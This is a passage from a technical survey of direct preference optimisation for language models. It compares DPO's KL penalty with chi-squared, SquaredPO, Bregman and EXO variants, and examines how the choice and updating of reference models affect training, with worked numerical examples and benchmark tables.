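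The Tülu team switched to length-normalised DPO because it was the only loss they tried that improved on the starting model overall. The others were standard DPO and SimPO, which uses no reference model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which trains on pairs of responses from weak models, cites this result to justify its choice of loss. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses the normalised loss with β = 5 for its experiments on OLMo 2. Many recipes therefore share a β of 5 largely because they are based on one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that 5 is the best value.

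Learning rates vary much more. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher rates than the Llama models for which the Tülu recipe was designed. It also lists β values of 0.03 to 0.1 for its reinforcement learning stage, but these are not comparable with the β of 5 in the DPO recipes, because in the reinforcement learning stage β multiplies an actual KL penalty.

The *Olmo 3* developers fixed β and searched over the learning rate and the number of preference pairs, because they had seen quality fall when training went too far. The two Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, ended up with less than a tenth of the Instruct model's learning rate. When both responses in a pair are 2,000 tokens long, the learning rate and the amount of data probably do far more than β to limit how far the model moves, although the report describes β as setting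 an implicit KL penalty. At that length, with a normalised β of 5, the sigmoid weight on a pair falls to half its starting value only when the relative margin reaches about 440 nats.

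## Replacing the KL penalty with a stricter one

Another option is to replace the KL penalty in DPO's derivation with one that grows faster as the policy moves away from the reference model. Unlike stopping early or lowering the learning rate, this changes the loss. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak for learning from a fixed dataset, so overoptimisation can occur even when training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

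### Large bets on rare responses

If rewards span a range R, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β can raise a response's probability by a factor z = π(y)/π_ref(y) of up to exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is e^10, or about 22,000. A response that the reference model writes once in 22,000 samples would make up half of the policy's output if its estimated reward were 1 and every other response's were 0. A dataset of a few thousand pairs probably doesn't contain that response, so the estimate would be little more than a guess.

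Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger with one prompt and four possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 |
| B | 5% | 1 |
| C | 5% | 0 |
| D | 40% | 0 |

If the dataset has ten pairs sampled from the reference model, there is a 12 per cent chance that neither B nor C appears in it. Suppose the learner knows that one of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which. If neither appears, both possibilities fit the data equally well, and the learner may wrongly settle on C. The next table shows the best policies for that wrong guess under DPO and χPO, the method Huang and colleagues propose.

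| Policy | A | C | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 58% | 10% | 0.33 |
| χPO, β = 1 | 55% | 7% | 0.32 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

At β = 0.1, DPO puts almost all the probability on C and does far worse than the reference model. A loses most of its probability even though it is the best response in the data, which is also an example of likelihood displacement. At β = 1, the wrong guess does little harm, but the policy also learns little. χPO at β = 0.1 still raises C's probability fivefold, but it keeps most of the probability on A and improves on the reference model.

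### Coverage and pessimism

Song and colleagues measured coverage by the largest probability ratio between a policy and the reference model. Huang and colleagues instead average the ratio over the policy's own responses:

C(π) = average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses sampled from π

A policy that always answers A has a coverage coefficient of 2, and one that always answers B has a coefficient of 20, where a larger coefficient means worse coverage. Their KL divergences are the logarithms of these coefficients, 0.7 and 3.0 nats, so the divergence grows much more slowly than the coefficient as responses become rarer.

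A learning method has a single-policy guarantee if the amount of data it needs to match a good policy depends only on how well the dataset covers that policy. In the example, such a method should do nearly as well as always answering A once it has enough data for a coefficient of 2. Under an all-policy guarantee, the amount depends on the worst-covered policy the network could represent, even if nobody would want that policy. DPO's known guarantees are all-policy guarantees, so they require global coverage, which is unrealistic for long responses.

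The usual way to get a single-policy guarantee is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest value that the data allow. To do this, a penalty has to grow at least as fast as the possible error in the estimated reward. If the typical error on the reference model's responses is e, measured as a root mean square, the average error on the policy's responses is at most

e · √C(π)

With e = 0.1, the error e√C is 0.2 when the coefficient C is 4 and 1 when it is 100. The chi-squared divergence, the average of ½(z − 1)² over the reference model's responses, equals (C(π) − 1)/2. Multiplied by β, it grows linearly with C, so it eventually overtakes the error, which grows as √C. Apart from a constant, the error minus the penalty is e√C − βC/2, which never exceeds e²/(2β), however badly the data cover the policy. A KL penalty can grow as slowly as log C, so it doesn't guarantee such a bound.

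### From the new penalty to a loss

DPO's derivation works for many penalties of the form

average of f(z) over the reference model's responses

These are called f-divergences. The KL divergence has f(z) = z log z. For a suitable f, the best policy satisfies

r(y) = β · f′(z) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where f′ is the slope of f. The prompt term cancels between two responses, as log Z did in DPO, and the loss for one pair becomes

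L = −log σ(β · [f′(z of chosen) − f′(z of rejected)])

The function f′ is called the link. For the KL divergence it is log z plus a constant, which gives back DPO.

The chi-squared divergence does not work on its own, because its best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 0.1, the formula requires their ratios to differ by 10, but two equally likely responses can have ratios of at most 2 and 0. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL term, whose slope falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero. The combined link is

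z + log z

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) is DPO with this link in place of log z. It also clips the implied reward difference between the two responses to the range from −2R to 2R, so a pair stops influencing training once its difference reaches either limit.

| Ratio z | DPO link | χPO link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 104.6 |

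The two links are almost the same for responses that lose probability and very different for those that gain it. χPO therefore discourages large increases and hardly changes the treatment of decreases.

The limit on increases follows from the link. The ratios average 1 over the reference model's responses, so at least one response has a ratio, and therefore a link, of at most 1. No other response's link can exceed that one's by more than R/β, so the largest possible ratio z satisfies z + log z ≤ 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the right side is 11 and the ratio is at most about 8.8, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty.

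### The guarantee and its assumptions

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO's average reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n)

Here C is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, n is the number of pairs, N is the number of policies the network can represent, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. V limits the implied reward difference between any two responses under any of those policies. If C is four times as large, the method needs four times as much data. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model and is 7.4 for R = 1 but 22,000 for R = 5.

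The proof assumes that:

- preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model
- the reference model generated both responses in each pair
- the network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty
- training finds the exact minimum of the loss
- V is finite and not too large

The Bradley–Terry assumption is essential. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee for arbitrary preferences, even when only two preference models are possible and the data cover the best policy well.

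The limit V matters most in determining whether the loss keeps a real policy close to the reference model. In the earlier example from Song and colleagues, two recorded responses each fell from 50 to 45 per cent, and a response outside the data gained the other 10 per cent. Both recorded responses then have a ratio of 0.9, so their links are equal and χPO's loss is the same as before training. The theorem excludes this policy because the unseen response's ratio would break the limit V. Huang and colleagues point out that excluding such policies loses nothing in theory, since χPO's best policy obeys the limit anyway. But the loss does not enforce the limit on responses outside the data, and clipping applies only to recorded pairs.

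### Why a supervised term is not enough

Several groups had proposed adding a supervised term to DPO as a form of pessimism. In the theoretical version, this term raises the log-probability of samples from the reference model. The argument starts from a pessimistic objective, which is to find the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible reward. It then reverses the order, choosing the reward first and then the best policy for it. This swap is valid if the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members, but the rewards a neural network can represent generally do not form a convex set.

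In the four-response example, the supervised term cannot break the tie between B and C. B and C are equally likely under the reference model, so the policy that favours B and the one that favours C give the reference model's samples the same average log-probability. If the network could also represent the average of the two rewards, with B and C both at 0.5, the supervised term would favour the resulting policy. At β = 0.1, that policy gives A a probability of 83 per cent and has a true average reward of 0.50.

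Huang and colleagues extend the example to two prompts and prove that no choice of β or weight on the supervised term fixes the problem. With a small β, the shortfall does not shrink as the dataset grows. With a larger β, it shrinks no faster than 1/log n, so halving it requires at least squaring the number of pairs. χPO's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it requires four times as many pairs. The example is a worst case built for the proof and does not contradict the benefits of likelihood terms in practice.

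### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with those in the dataset. They averaged the win rates over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
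| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO's advantage is its tolerance of bad settings. With a small β, DPO's summaries became almost worthless while χPO's stayed about as good as the dataset's. The best results of the two methods were within the margin of error, however, and χPO also got worse after four passes at β = 0.05. χPO's KL divergence was much lower than DPO's at the same β, which is a fair sign that the change works as intended. But β multiplies a stronger penalty in χPO, so equal values of β do not mean equally strict training.

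These runs also used a softer link than the one in the main theorem, because large ratios made training unstable. Huang and colleagues replaced z with a power of z and searched over two values for the power and two for the weight on log z. DPO had no corresponding settings to tune. Most of the settings they chose appear to use the power 1/4. With a weight of 1 on log z, that power raises the largest possible ratio at R = 1 and β = 0.1 from 8.8 to about 500. They expect similar guarantees to hold for such links, but to improve more slowly as data grow.

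### Which penalties work

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* credits Wang and colleagues with extending DPO to general f-divergences. They required f to be convex, with an invertible slope that is undefined at zero. The paper proves that f need not be convex and that, if the slope of f(z) has a limit as z approaches zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity. This condition keeps the best policy from giving any response zero probability.

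The paper's other condition concerns likelihood displacement, and extends the argument of Asadi and colleagues about a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. That restricted penalty leads to the same loss as the full one for any suitable f. Its best policy satisfies

f′(z) = (r(y) − r_max)/β

for each recorded response, as long as unseen responses keep some probability. Here r_max is the highest reward of any unseen response. If r(y) is no higher than r_max, the right side is zero or negative, so z can be no larger than the point where f has its minimum. That point is 0.37 for the KL divergence and 0.57 for χPO. The paper calls f displacement-resistant if the minimum is at 1 or above, because the argument then no longer forces a fall. The condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but the paper does not prove that it is sufficient.

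SquaredPO, the paper's proposed loss, uses f(z) = ½(log z)², which meets both conditions. Its link is (log z)/z, which amounts to DPO with β divided by each response's ratio. The link is −23 at z = 0.1, so a response that falls to a tenth of its reference probability has a very low implied reward. The link rises only until z = e and then falls, so a chosen response at twice its reference probability has the same implied reward as one at four times its reference probability. The loss stops raising a chosen response's probability once its log-ratio reaches 1 nat, and lowers it beyond that.

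SquaredPO is therefore strict in a different way from χPO. The table applies three divergences to two changes in a policy.

| Change from the reference model | KL | Chi-squared | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response rises from e^(−10) to 50%, and the rest halve | 4.3 | 2,750 | 0.24 |
| A response falls from 50% to e^(−10), and the rest double | 0.69 | 0.50 | 21.8 |

The chi-squared divergence heavily penalises placing high probability on a response that is rare under the reference model. SquaredPO's divergence penalises this less than KL does, but it heavily penalises sharply lowering the probability of a common response. It addresses displacement but is poorly suited to the coverage problem that Huang and colleagues describe.

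The paper compared the three losses on Llama 3 8B Instruct, again with Reddit summaries. It used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with the starting model's, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no change.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
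| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but no method clearly improved on the starting model. The experiment therefore tests whether the losses avoid harming the model, but gives little evidence of how much they can improve it. On AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, the three models scored almost the same after one pass. All runs used standard DPO settings, so tuning might improve SquaredPO's results.

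The effect on displacement was clearer. Under DPO, 99.6 per cent of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO. For a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6 and 1.6 per cent. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but they lost less.

### What strictness costs

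A limit on probability ratios also limits good changes, so the stricter penalty is a disadvantage if the estimated rewards are reliable. Suppose 1 per cent of the reference model's answers are good and deserve a reward of 1, and the rest deserve 0. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty produces good answers 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 8.7 per cent under χPO's penalty. To reach 90 per cent, χPO would need a β of about 0.01, which would also weaken its protection against wrong rewards.

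The limit is also very tight for long responses. A ratio of 11 is a log-ratio of 2.4 nats for the whole response, or 0.012 nats per token over 200 tokens. A policy within χPO's limit at β = 0.1 would stay much closer to its reference model than the DPO runs of Song and colleagues, which diverged by 45 nats or more. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues used a softer link and smaller values of β.

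### Keeping the target and changing the fit

Bregman preference optimisation changes DPO without changing the penalty. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, count it against f-divergence methods that they alter DPO's best policy, although for Huang and colleagues that is the purpose. Their own method keeps that policy and changes how training approaches it. With m as the relative margin, they define

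ρ = e^(−βm)

which is the model's odds that the rejected response beats the chosen one. The aim is to match these odds to the true odds in the preference data. A Bregman divergence measures the mismatch as the gap between a curve h at the true odds and the tangent to h drawn at the model's odds. After dropping a constant, the loss for one pair is

L = h′(ρ) · ρ − h(ρ) − h′(1/ρ)

The curve h must be strictly convex and twice differentiable. If the network can represent any policy, every such h leads to the same best policy as DPO, and one choice of h gives the DPO loss.

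These losses differ in how they weight pairs. The least-squares choice gives ρ² − 2/ρ, whose gradient weight grows with the margin once the policy has learned a pair. At β = 0.1 and a margin of 50 nats, this weight is 74 times its starting value, while DPO's has fallen to about 1 per cent of its own. Kim and colleagues propose a family of curves with an adjustable shape and a scaling factor that keeps the gradients near DPO's size. They also prove that, for every valid h, the loss on a single pair always pushes the margin up. None of these losses sets a finite target margin for a unanimous pair, so they do not make the constraint stricter.

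The new losses improved both win rate and entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are, on dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, whereas f-divergence variants improved one but worsened the other. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, Kim and colleagues report a length-corrected win rate of 55.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. Neither result measures distance from the reference model, and varied responses can still be far from it.

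### Forward and reverse KL

The direction of the KL divergence that DPO minimises may also matter. As the derivation of DPO showed, maximising reward minus the KL penalty means minimising the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the policy's own responses. Here the target π* is the best policy. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that DPO instead minimises the forward divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), which averages over the target's responses. Both divergences are zero when the policy equals the target, so the direction matters only when the network cannot represent the target exactly.

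For example, suppose the target gives "New York" and "Los Angeles" 49 per cent each, and "New Angeles" and "Los York" 1 per cent each. If a policy must choose the two words independently, minimising the forward divergence gives all four answers 25 per cent, so half its answers name cities that don't exist. Minimising the reverse divergence gives one of the real cities about 95 per cent, and the policy almost never names the other. A real language model can make the second word depend on the first, but it may be unable to match other targets.

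Ji and colleagues prove their result for a generalised DPO loss with many responses per prompt and graded labels from a reward model, in the limit of infinitely many responses. Ordinary DPO uses two responses and a single preference between them, so the result is only suggestive for it.

Their alternative, EXO, fits in the reverse direction. For a preference pair, it smooths the label by a small ε and uses the loss

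L = p · log(p/(1 − ε)) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/ε), where p = σ(βm)

This loss has the same target margin as label-smoothed DPO, which is 22 nats when ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1. But it flattens out on both sides, so a pair has little influence if the policy ranks it very wrongly.

On film reviews, Ji and colleagues found that EXO reached a higher reward than DPO at the same divergence from the starting model. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred EXO's summaries to the starting model's 83 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for DPO's. With scores from a reward model, results from the generalised DPO loss improved with four responses per prompt but got worse with eight, as expected if more responses bring the loss closer to the forward divergence. The pairwise comparison is less clear evidence about the direction of the divergence, because only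 EXO used smoothed labels, which also gave it a finite target and a bounded loss. Either could account for part of the gap.

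## How the choice and updating of the reference model change what is learned

DPO and IPO use the reference model only through the reference margin, which usually comes from a frozen copy of the initial policy. Several groups have corrected this margin, taken it from a stronger model, or recomputed it during training. All these changes affect when the updates from a preference pair start to shrink. Recomputing the margin also stops the loss from comparing the policy with the initial policy.

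### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response more probable than the chosen one, with a margin of −3 nats, and training has raised the policy's margin to −1. The policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability, but its margin relative to the reference is already +2, so at β = 1 DPO's sigmoid weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.119. Yuan and colleagues, who give this example, call such pairs pessimistic and the early drop in weight "premature satisfaction".

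At β = 0.1 the weight would still be 0.45, and it would take margins of −30 and −10 nats to bring it down to 0.119. Margins of that size are common between long responses. If each token adds about −1 nat to a response's log-probability, a chosen answer that is 30 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of about −30 nats. A negative reference margin may therefore reflect length more than quality.

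Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Unlike the accuracy of the implicit rewards, ranking accuracy does not depend on the reference model. Four widely used preference-trained models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, scored between 40 and 42 per cent on one public dataset, which is worse than guessing. They scored 53 or 54 per cent when log-probabilities were divided by response length. If training had reached the exact optimum of its objective, accuracy without this division would have been above 90 per cent at typical values of β.

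The reason is easy to state for DPO. If the reference margin is −c, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is down to −log σ(βc). Every pair starts at 0.693, and at β = 0.1 the required values are:

| Reference margin (nats) | Loss at which the ranking flips |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.55 |
| −20 | 0.13 |
| −50 | 0.007 |

Training can lower the average loss a good deal without correcting many wrongly ranked pairs. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO for five passes over Anthropic's dialogue data. When the validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened margins that were already positive.

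Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) found in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that a smaller β flips more pairs, using a fine-tuned Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback. The last column is the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| β | Pairs ranked correctly by implicit reward | Pairs ranked correctly by probability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 43.5% | 7.6% |
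| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.3% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.4% |

The model in the last row ranks the recorded responses best but writes worse answers than the two above it. Chen and colleagues also saw ranking accuracy and win rate diverge during a single DPO run. Both rose while the policy's weights were close to their starting values, then the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, so a policy that ranks many pairs in the wrong order is not necessarily bad.

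### Ignoring the reference model where it disagrees with the label

Yuan and colleagues propose a small change to the loss, Hybrid-DPO:

L = −log σ(β · [policy margin − max(0, reference margin)])

If the reference margin is positive, this is DPO. If it is negative, the loss replaces it with zero. In the example with margins of −3 and −1, the bracket becomes −1 and the sigmoid weight at β = 1 is 0.731 instead of 0.119. (They shorten the name to HyPO, but the method is unrelated to Song and colleagues' HyPO.)

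With this change, the loss no longer corresponds to the penalised objective. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, the reference model favours B by 4 nats, and 60 per cent of judges prefer A. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives A a probability of 51 per cent under DPO, 92 per cent under Hybrid-DPO, and 98 per cent under a loss with no reference model. Hybrid-DPO keeps a small part of the anchoring because the reference margin is positive in the records where B won.

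In a comparison on Llama 3 8B with the same starting point and settings, the policy ranked 55.9 per cent of held-out pairs correctly after DPO, 56.3 per cent after DPO with an added likelihood term, and 60.4 per cent after Hybrid-DPO. Hybrid-DPO also gave better answers, winning 56 per cent of direct comparisons with DPO.

The main benchmark results use a fuller version of the method. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. TR-DPO updates the reference model during training, and SimPO has no reference model.

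| Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6% | 24.9% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1% | 36.5% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3% | 31.8% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9% | 46.7% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

The fuller version takes its reference margins from a model already trained with SimPO and subtracts 10 nats from each margin so that training pushes harder. On the Llama 3 base model, removing the stronger reference model lowers the score from 34.7 to 29.3 per cent, below SimPO's 30.7. Removing the 10-nat subtraction as well lowers it to 28.8. The change to the loss therefore accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points gained over DPO, and the lead over SimPO depends on having trained a SimPO model first.

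Hybrid-DPO also lowered mathematics scores more than DPO did. On the GSM8K problems, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 74.8 per cent before training, 73.5 after DPO and 70.3 after Hybrid-DPO. Wrong labels are another risk for Hybrid-DPO. When an annotator has marked the worse response as chosen, a good reference model will often have a negative margin on that pair. DPO's updates then shrink early, while Hybrid-DPO keeps training the policy towards the worse response, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. KTO instead gives little weight to examples where the policy strongly conflicts with the label.

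### Stronger reference models

A better reference model reduces the need for this correction less than one would expect. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama 3 8B. Even for the version trained with SimPO, about 45 per cent of the margins were negative.

Liu and colleagues tested stronger reference models. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, with either the model itself, Mistral 7B Instruct or Llama 3 70B Instruct as the reference. On their own, Mistral 7B Instruct scores 20.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct scores 34.4 per cent. The table gives the best result over several values of β.

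| Policy | Before training | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

Tulu 2 is built on Llama 2, so in both rows the best reference model came from the policy's own family. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference model helps only if it is compatible with the policy. Compatible models don't need to share a tokenizer, since Llama 2 and Llama 3 use different ones. The evidence is limited because it covers four combinations and Tulu 2's gain of 0.7 points is about the size of the benchmark's sampling error, although the Mistral result is more convincing.

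With a well-matched stronger reference model, the best β was 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the policy was its own reference. This may be because a tight constraint does less harm when it ties the policy to a good model. Another possible explanation is that the relative margins no longer start at zero when the two models differ from the start, which changes the gradient weights. If one pair has a policy margin of −2 and a reference margin of 5, and another has these values swapped, their sigmoid weights at β = 1 are 0.999 and 0.001. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the stronger model separates better than the policy does. At β = 0.01, the weights are 0.517 and 0.483, so the reference model has little effect on the weighting.

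A stronger reference model affects only the size of each update, so it cannot supply an answer that is missing from the data. In the experiment, neither policy outperformed its stronger reference model. Mistral 7B came within half a point of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Tulu 2 stayed far below Llama 3 70B Instruct.

A developer without a suitable stronger model can train one. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO, then trained the original Mistral 7B again on the same data, using the first trained model as the reference. The second model scored 16.8 per cent at β = 1, half a point above the first, but scored lower than the first at the other four values of β. In 2025, Pan and colleagues turned this two-pass procedure into a method called Pre-DPO. Yuan and colleagues say that the reference model in Pre-DPO implicitly reweights the training examples. The first pass identifies the pairs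 that the policy can learn, and the second gives those pairs more weight.

### Several reference models at once

If one stronger model helps, several might help more. Multiple-reference preference optimisation (MRPO), a method by Le and colleagues, replaces the reference model's probability for a response with a weighted combination:

π_ref = 1 / (w₁/π₁ + w₂/π₂ + …)

Here the weights w add up to 1. The combination is a weighted harmonic mean, so the smallest probability dominates it. If one reference model gives a response a log-probability of −40 and another gives it −60, equal weights produce a combined value of −59.3. Moving 90 per cent of the weight to the first model only raises this to −57.7. For long responses, the combination mostly follows whichever model assigns the lowest probability, and the weights have little effect. A related method, MDPO, computes a separate DPO loss for each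 reference model and averages the losses.

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, compared ways of choosing the weights for the reference models. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets, using seven reference models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their own weighting schemes, which rely on validation data, the previous batch or trial and error during training, did better than the original scheme, but ordinary DPO with a single reference model did better still. On the safety dataset, six of the seven reference models, each used alone, beat every combination. On UltraFeedback, the only combination that beat the single reference models was MDPO weighted by each model's validation accuracy, and its lead was within the margin of error. The original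 weighting scheme failed on UltraFeedback within five batches because its gradients stopped being valid numbers.

Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of a single reference model matters little and that the model serves mainly as a check on grammatical coherence. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' results, but the two studies measured different things. Wu and Echarghaoui scored length-normalised ranking accuracy on held-out pairs and did not evaluate generated text. Since ranking accuracy and answer quality can move in opposite directions, their result does not rule out an effect on what the trained model writes.

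### Updating the reference model during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference model as training proceeds. They call their versions TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO, after trust-region methods, which optimise within a limited range around the current solution. With θ for the policy's parameters, the two kinds of update are:

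- soft, after every training step: θ_ref ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_ref
- hard, after every k training steps: θ_ref ← θ

A hard update makes the two models identical again, so every relative margin returns to zero. In the opening example, the reference margin rises from −3 to −1, and the sigmoid weight returns from 0.119 to 0.5, the same weight the pair had at the start of training. IPO's target is also now measured from the current margin, so at β = 0.1 each hard update lets the margin grow by up to 5 more nats.

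With soft updates, the reference model can track the policy very closely. At α = 0.6, the reference model is an average of recent policies whose mean age is two thirds of a step. After ten steps, the original model's weight in that average is about one part in 10,000.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the three losses on Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, which gives nine comparisons per task. GPT-4 judged 500 answers in each comparison. The table shows the number of comparisons in which training with a moving reference model won more often than training with a fixed one.

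| Update | Anthropic dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, α = 0.6 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Hard, every 512 steps | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The win rates of 51 to 34 per cent in the bottom right cell are hard to explain. At the published batch size, one pass through the summarisation pairs takes about 573 steps, so the reference model changed only once, about 61 steps before the end, when the learning rate was already low. Some other difference between the runs may have contributed to the gap.

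More frequent hard updates did clear damage on the Pythia models. On dialogue, an update every 64 steps made TR-DPO lose to DPO by 51 to 30 per cent, and TR-KTO lose to KTO by 88 to 3. On Llama 3 8B, by contrast, TR-DPO and TR-IPO did best with much faster schedules:

| Loss and starting model | Fixed | Soft, α = 0.8 | Hard, every 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, base | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
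| IPO, base | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| KTO, base | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| DPO, Instruct | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| IPO, Instruct | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| KTO, Instruct | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

These are again length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the figures for fixed reference models come from another group's paper and the researchers compared many schedules on this same benchmark. With α between 0.1 and 0.4, TR-DPO scored between 17 and 20 per cent on the base model, barely different from DPO. However, Yuan and colleagues also found a large gap on the base model, where TR-DPO scored 31.8 per cent and DPO 24.3. At α = 0.9, or with hard updates more often than every 16 steps, training and text generation became unstable.

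The extra computation adds only 3 to 7 per cent to training time, but the reference model has to stay in memory because its log-probabilities change.

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gains in terms of the curvature of the loss. As the sigmoid weight shrinks, the loss surface flattens, and if training has started to lower the probability of both responses, this may be hard to reverse. Updating the reference model restores the curvature. In a toy problem with a small recurrent network, moving the reference model kept DPO and IPO from shifting probability to sequences outside the data. But the explanation fits the larger runs less well. In the dialogue runs at β = 0.05, the average sigmoid weight stayed above about 0.43 even with a fixed reference model. The part of the curvature that depends on this weight w is w(1 − w), which is 0.245 at 0.43, close to its maximum of 0.25. The loss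 had therefore not flattened for a typical pair, though some pairs may have had much lower weights.

*Humanline*, the 2025 work that applies prospect theory's distorted probabilities to training, also copies a recent version of the policy into the reference model every few steps (syncing). The aim is to keep the reference close to the current model, so that training can use recorded data in place of fresh samples. The method also clips each token's probability ratio, which limits how much any one token can contribute between syncs but not how far the policy moves over many syncs.

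### Repeated updates in theory

Suppose, as an idealisation, that rewards are fixed and each round finds the exact best policy, with the previous round's policy as its reference model. Every round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. After n rounds the factor is exp(nr/β), the same as one round with β divided by n, so even a penalty that looks strict in every round does not limit the total movement from the original model. In the earlier two-response case with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the better response has a probability of 0.73 after one round, 0.88 after two and 0.99995 after ten.

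Keeping some of the original model in the mixture would restore a limit on how far the policy can move from it. If each new reference model's log-probabilities are a weighted average, with 90 per cent of the weight on the latest policy and 10 per cent on the original model, then after normalisation the rounds converge to the policy that a single run at β/10 would give. TR-DPO's soft update does not impose this limit because it mixes the policy with the previous reference model, so the original model's share shrinks towards zero.

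Training on preferences can be less stable than training on fixed rewards. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses IPO when the policy from one round influences both the next reference model and the responses that judges compare. It proves that the policy can oscillate without settling if preferences form a cycle, updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy. In a small example of this pattern, again with exact optimisation, judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. β is 0.1, and each round's policy becomes both the next reference model and the only source of samples.

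| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 17% | 30% | 53% |
| 5 | 11% | 77% | 12% |
| 8 | 94% | 4% | 2% |

The favourite response changes from A to C to B and back to A, and becomes more dominant each time. With a fixed reference model and evenly spread samples, all three responses would have the same average win rate, so the policy would not move.

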